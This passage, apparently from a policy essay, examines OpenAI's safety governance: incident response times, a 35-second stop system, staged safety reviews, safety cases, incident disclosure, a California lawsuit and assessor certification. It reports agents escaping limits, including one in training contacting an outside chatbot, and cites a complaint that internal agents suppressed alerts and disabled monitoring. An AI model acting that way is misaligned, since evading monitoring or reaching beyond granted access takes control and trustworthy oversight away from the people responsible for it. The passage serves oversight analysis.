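An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An OpenAI agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and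 added two independent barriers.

This was much better than in July, when an attack ran for days without anyone at OpenAI noticing. But if the alert was in the most severe category, staff took about five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. The monitors were fast, and most of the delay came after a person became involved.

OpenAI has since dealt with part of that delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works even if the researcher who wrote a program didn't include a way to stop it, and if Control Room itself fails, the models stop. However, it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to intervene.

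### Reviews before a model moves on

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The reviewers look at the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence isn't good enough.

Like the briefings at the veterans' hospitals, these reviews consult people who know the risks before a major decision. A course should therefore be more useful to reviewers than to staff who never attend a review.

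OpenAI also wants to require structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and says that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

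A safety case could be much more informative than a general promise, but it could also become a formality if a team writes it to justify a launch date it has already chosen. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if OpenAI published failed safety cases and what it did about them.

Under OpenAI's new disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This fits the EU code's idea of a reporting channel that staff use. The group consists of company leaders, though, so some members may be deciding whether to publish incidents that embarrass them.

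In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of publishing too little. The state says the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of them publicly.

In its lawsuit, California calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has published since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

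The case relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law, any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The order could affect safety more than the fines would, because a judge can require a company to monitor its tests, while a body that certifies staff can only withdraw a certificate.

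### When AI writes most of the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a course that teaches engineers to write safer code affects less of what the company builds. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes to its code each month, and 2% of them contain a safety flaw. A course prevents a quarter of the flaws in code that people write themselves:

Engineers write all the code: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 5 flaws prevented

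Engineers write a tenth of it: 100 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5 flaws prevented

The same course now has a tenth of the effect. The other 18 flaws are in code written by AI, and engineers can catch those only by reviewing it. A different course that raised the share they catch from 40% to 50% would stop 1.8 more flaws a month, or 0.6 more if engineers had time to read only a third of the AI's changes. Training in how to review code is therefore more useful than training in how to write it, if the company gives people time to review.

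Software is also taking over some of the checking. OpenAI expects staff who use its coding assistant, Codex, to run it with an automatic reviewer that assesses risky actions and can send them back to the user. The company thinks AI models will soon do most security work, and in the long term it wants monitoring systems to shut down severe problems without waiting for a person.

If that works, people would no longer make even on-call decisions like the one on 27 June. But automated checks can fail too. According to the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Someone who understands the system well has to notice such failures.

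People make fewer of the decisions now, but the ones they still make matter more. A manager's mistake about which systems the agents may use can affect every change the agents make, while colleagues can usually find and fix one bad function written by a careless engineer. At OpenAI, models in the second stage can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI describes the move to this stage as a major change in risk.

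A frontier AI company may therefore gain little from sending thousands of engineers on a general course. It would probably do better to give intensive, practical training to the few dozen people who set agents' permissions, design their rewards and tests, respond to alerts and approve restarts. Nobody has tested this in an experiment, but it fits the evidence from finance, where branch supervisors' training seems to have affected the people they supervised.

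### Certifying the people who check

Britain's consortium for the AI assurance profession will develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for outside assessors. It will also work out what information companies should give assessors. A scheme to certify or register assessors could follow once these are in place.

Certifying outside assessors avoids some of the problems with certifying builders. An engineer who knows about a danger may stay silent because a launch is close, but an assessor is paid to report it. One good assessor can also examine systems at many companies. And a hospital that buys an AI system often can't judge whether an assessor is competent, so a certificate that is hard to earn would be useful evidence.

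Assessors often take payment from the company they assess, and may lose its business after a harsh report. They also can't make a developer fix anything unless a customer, insurer or regulator refuses to accept the system until the developer does.

Certifying individuals is only one option. ISO/IEC has already set competence and impartiality rules for organisations that audit AI management systems. Applying these rules to the whole firm makes sense because an honest auditor can do little if the firm depends on keeping the client happy.

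The July incident also shows that outside investigations depend on access. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune, OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the team's observations in late May, the alert on 27 June and the repairs on 5 July. To examine those earlier decisions, the investigators would have needed the right to choose which weeks to study and access to the records and staff involved, which a certificate would not have given them.
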